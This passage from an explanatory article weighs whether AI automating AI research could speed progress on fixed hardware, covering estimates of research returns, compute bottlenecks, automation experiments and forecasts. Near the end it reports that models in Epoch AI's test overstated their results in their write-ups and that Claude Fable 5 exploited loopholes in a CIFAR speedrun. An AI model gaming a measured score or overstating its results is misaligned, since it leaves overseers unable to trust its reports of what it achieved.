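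Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over all AI research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first doubling, that is about a 30-fold gain within a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

If r is close to 1, it makes little difference at first whether it is above or below 1. From the same starting speed, a thousandfold gain takes about 8 months if r is 1.07, 10 months if it is exactly 1 and between 14 and 15 months if it is 0.9. The difference becomes very large only if the process continues for many more doublings.

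### Published estimates of r

Tadepalli compares his result with several earlier ones. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for computer vision in 2025. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for both language models and vision in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher estimate by dividing a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by threefold yearly growth in research effort.

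| Estimate | Domain | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (Forethought) | AI software in general | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
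| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Eth and Davidson chose their range by judgement. They started from efficiency estimates for several fields, which ran from 0.8 for chess to about 4 for algorithms in general, and raised them to allow for new abilities and for gains from later stages of training. They warn readers to be especially sceptical of the figure of 4, which comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

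The range of 1 to 4 also describes a period when computing power was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which AI does the research on fixed hardware. The lower range applies to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but it doesn't settle whether one would happen.

Tadepalli's result depends heavily on which measure of efficiency he uses. The fall in the cost of running models would by itself give an r of about 1.4. Another of his four sources, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, would give about 0.1. The low figure may be more relevant than it looks if hardware is fixed, because developers could no longer benefit from methods that need ever larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected training runs to keep growing, and might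 find others if the growth stopped. Nobody has been able to test this, because computing has grown throughout the period.

The measure of research effort is just as uncertain. Tadepalli counts staff, but companies have also been buying more computing for their researchers. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending and computing the rest, and that this computing grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's supply of AI chips has. Research effort then grows at about 1.08 a year, and r falls to 0.85.

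Effort may have grown faster still in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up in proportion, estimates of r from earlier years are too high for today.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines, because a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. Efficiency is how much work AI can do per unit of computing on research tasks it can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks it can handle at all.

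Tasks that still need people limit how much research can gain from better efficiency. Suppose a tenth of research tasks need people, and a project needs every task in fixed proportion. Even with unlimited AI labour, a team could become at most ten times as productive, by moving all its people to that tenth. Tadepalli's baseline assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times.

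A company needs better efficiency to run more AI researchers on the same chips. Better capability alone does not increase their number. If the chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and those researchers learn to do twice as many kinds of task, the company still has only 1,000 of them.

For progress to keep accelerating, both kinds need a return above 1. The efficiency return is the 1.07 calculated above. Tadepalli estimates the capability return in four steps:

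1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more computing for the rest.
3. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This figure comes from how long people took on the 96 tasks in METR's test.
4. After adjusting for how far tasks can substitute for each other and dividing by the growth in research staff, the capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

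On these figures, the efficiency condition is harder to meet because the length of tasks AI can do has grown much faster than its running efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, efficiency had the lower return 80% of the time. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and only the capability condition held in another 37%.

The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions under the ranges Tadepalli chose. It is not a forecast, and the model leaves out some important obstacles. Almost half the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

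The capability estimate is probably less secure than its high central value suggests. METR chose its tasks to measure AI systems, and they may not represent the work of an AI laboratory. Long projects with unclear goals are especially hard to turn into a test. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

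Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get a less favourable result. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r at 1, research has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace, so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a more recent model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high, but even a fourfold gain would work out to only 9% per point. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate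 the current gain.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

The main objection to an explosion on fixed hardware is that AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing. Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other development. If AI made researchers a thousand times as numerous but the number of chips stayed the same, most of them might spend their time waiting to run a test.

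How much this would slow research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so more thinking alone doesn't help, just as a bus company that already has a driver for every bus gains nothing by hiring more. When σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

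Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed. In their basic model, staff and computing were strong substitutes. When they applied a second model to the same data, allowing for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, σ was about zero, meaning that neither could substitute for the other.

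The difference comes from how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments are enough, a company with ten times as much computing can run ten times as many. If an experiment has to be about as large as the company's best model, and that model has also grown tenfold, the company can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research computing and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

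Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. Better methods reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a laptop might one day be enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. A large AI workforce could check every design for mistakes, stop failing tests early and study the results more closely. It could also focus on improvements that need little computing, such as better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools. OpenAI also accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

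The last example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was predicting how a method it already used would perform at a larger scale. That is easier than working out which new method will work best at that scale. The Chinchilla correction, for example, saved little compute in small training runs. If the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale, researchers running small experiments will miss many of them, and Whitfill and Wu's second model is closer to the truth.

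Training time could also limit the speed of progress, because a leading model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could train its next model with ten times as much effective compute and still cut training from two months to 20 days. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

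An experiment could settle much of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### Tests of AI as an inventor

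In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human-made method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the paper describing it, and they could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

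GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they had already been exposed to it, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such methods.

This is the most direct evidence on whether AI can find large improvements by itself, but it covers only one method. The test is also demanding, because Owen and Bye compare the models with a successful published idea, which most human research projects do not produce either. A fairer test of research productivity would compare what people and AI achieve on average with the same budget.

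AI does better at improving methods that already work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an agent that Karpathy set to work on nanochat. In about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, none of which Karpathy had found himself. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%, an average of only about half a percent each.

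Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree. An AI system can quickly pick everything up to a certain height, but reaching higher takes a more capable version. That would produce a burst of progress with each new model, followed by a slowdown. This fits the evidence from nanochat and from Epoch AI's test, although the models may just have needed more time.

AI systems can also cheat when they are asked to improve a measured score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to make an image-recognition network train faster to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 stood out for its results and for exploiting loopholes in the rules. Reported gains of this kind need checking before they count as gains in efficiency.

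AI is already speeding up research inside AI companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These findings are consistent with Epoch AI's test, since a model can make researchers much faster at well-defined work without inventing major new methods. And if the remaining improvements are harder to find, doing tasks twice as fast may not make efficiency grow twice as fast.

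### What forecasters conclude

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will go on to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030.

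Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Critics point out that AI still does little to open up new fields or ask important new questions. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work and don't need a theory of why. He thinks much of the field's progress has come from persistence and from combining known ideas, which current systems do very well. As an example, he cites an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

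The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI will soon do much more of the thinking that research needs, but it is weaker evidence about experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while the only sure way to find out whether a new method improves a very large model is to train one. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could become excellent at AI research and still speed it up much less than it has sped up mathematics.

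In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, says the evidence is too weak to be confident that AI could keep accelerating its own progress through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing and data. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

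A year earlier, most forecasters would have sided with Erdil. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 8%. AI now does much more of the research, which is a good reason to raise those figures, but researchers can't tell by how much because they still have no reliable estimate of r on fixed hardware.
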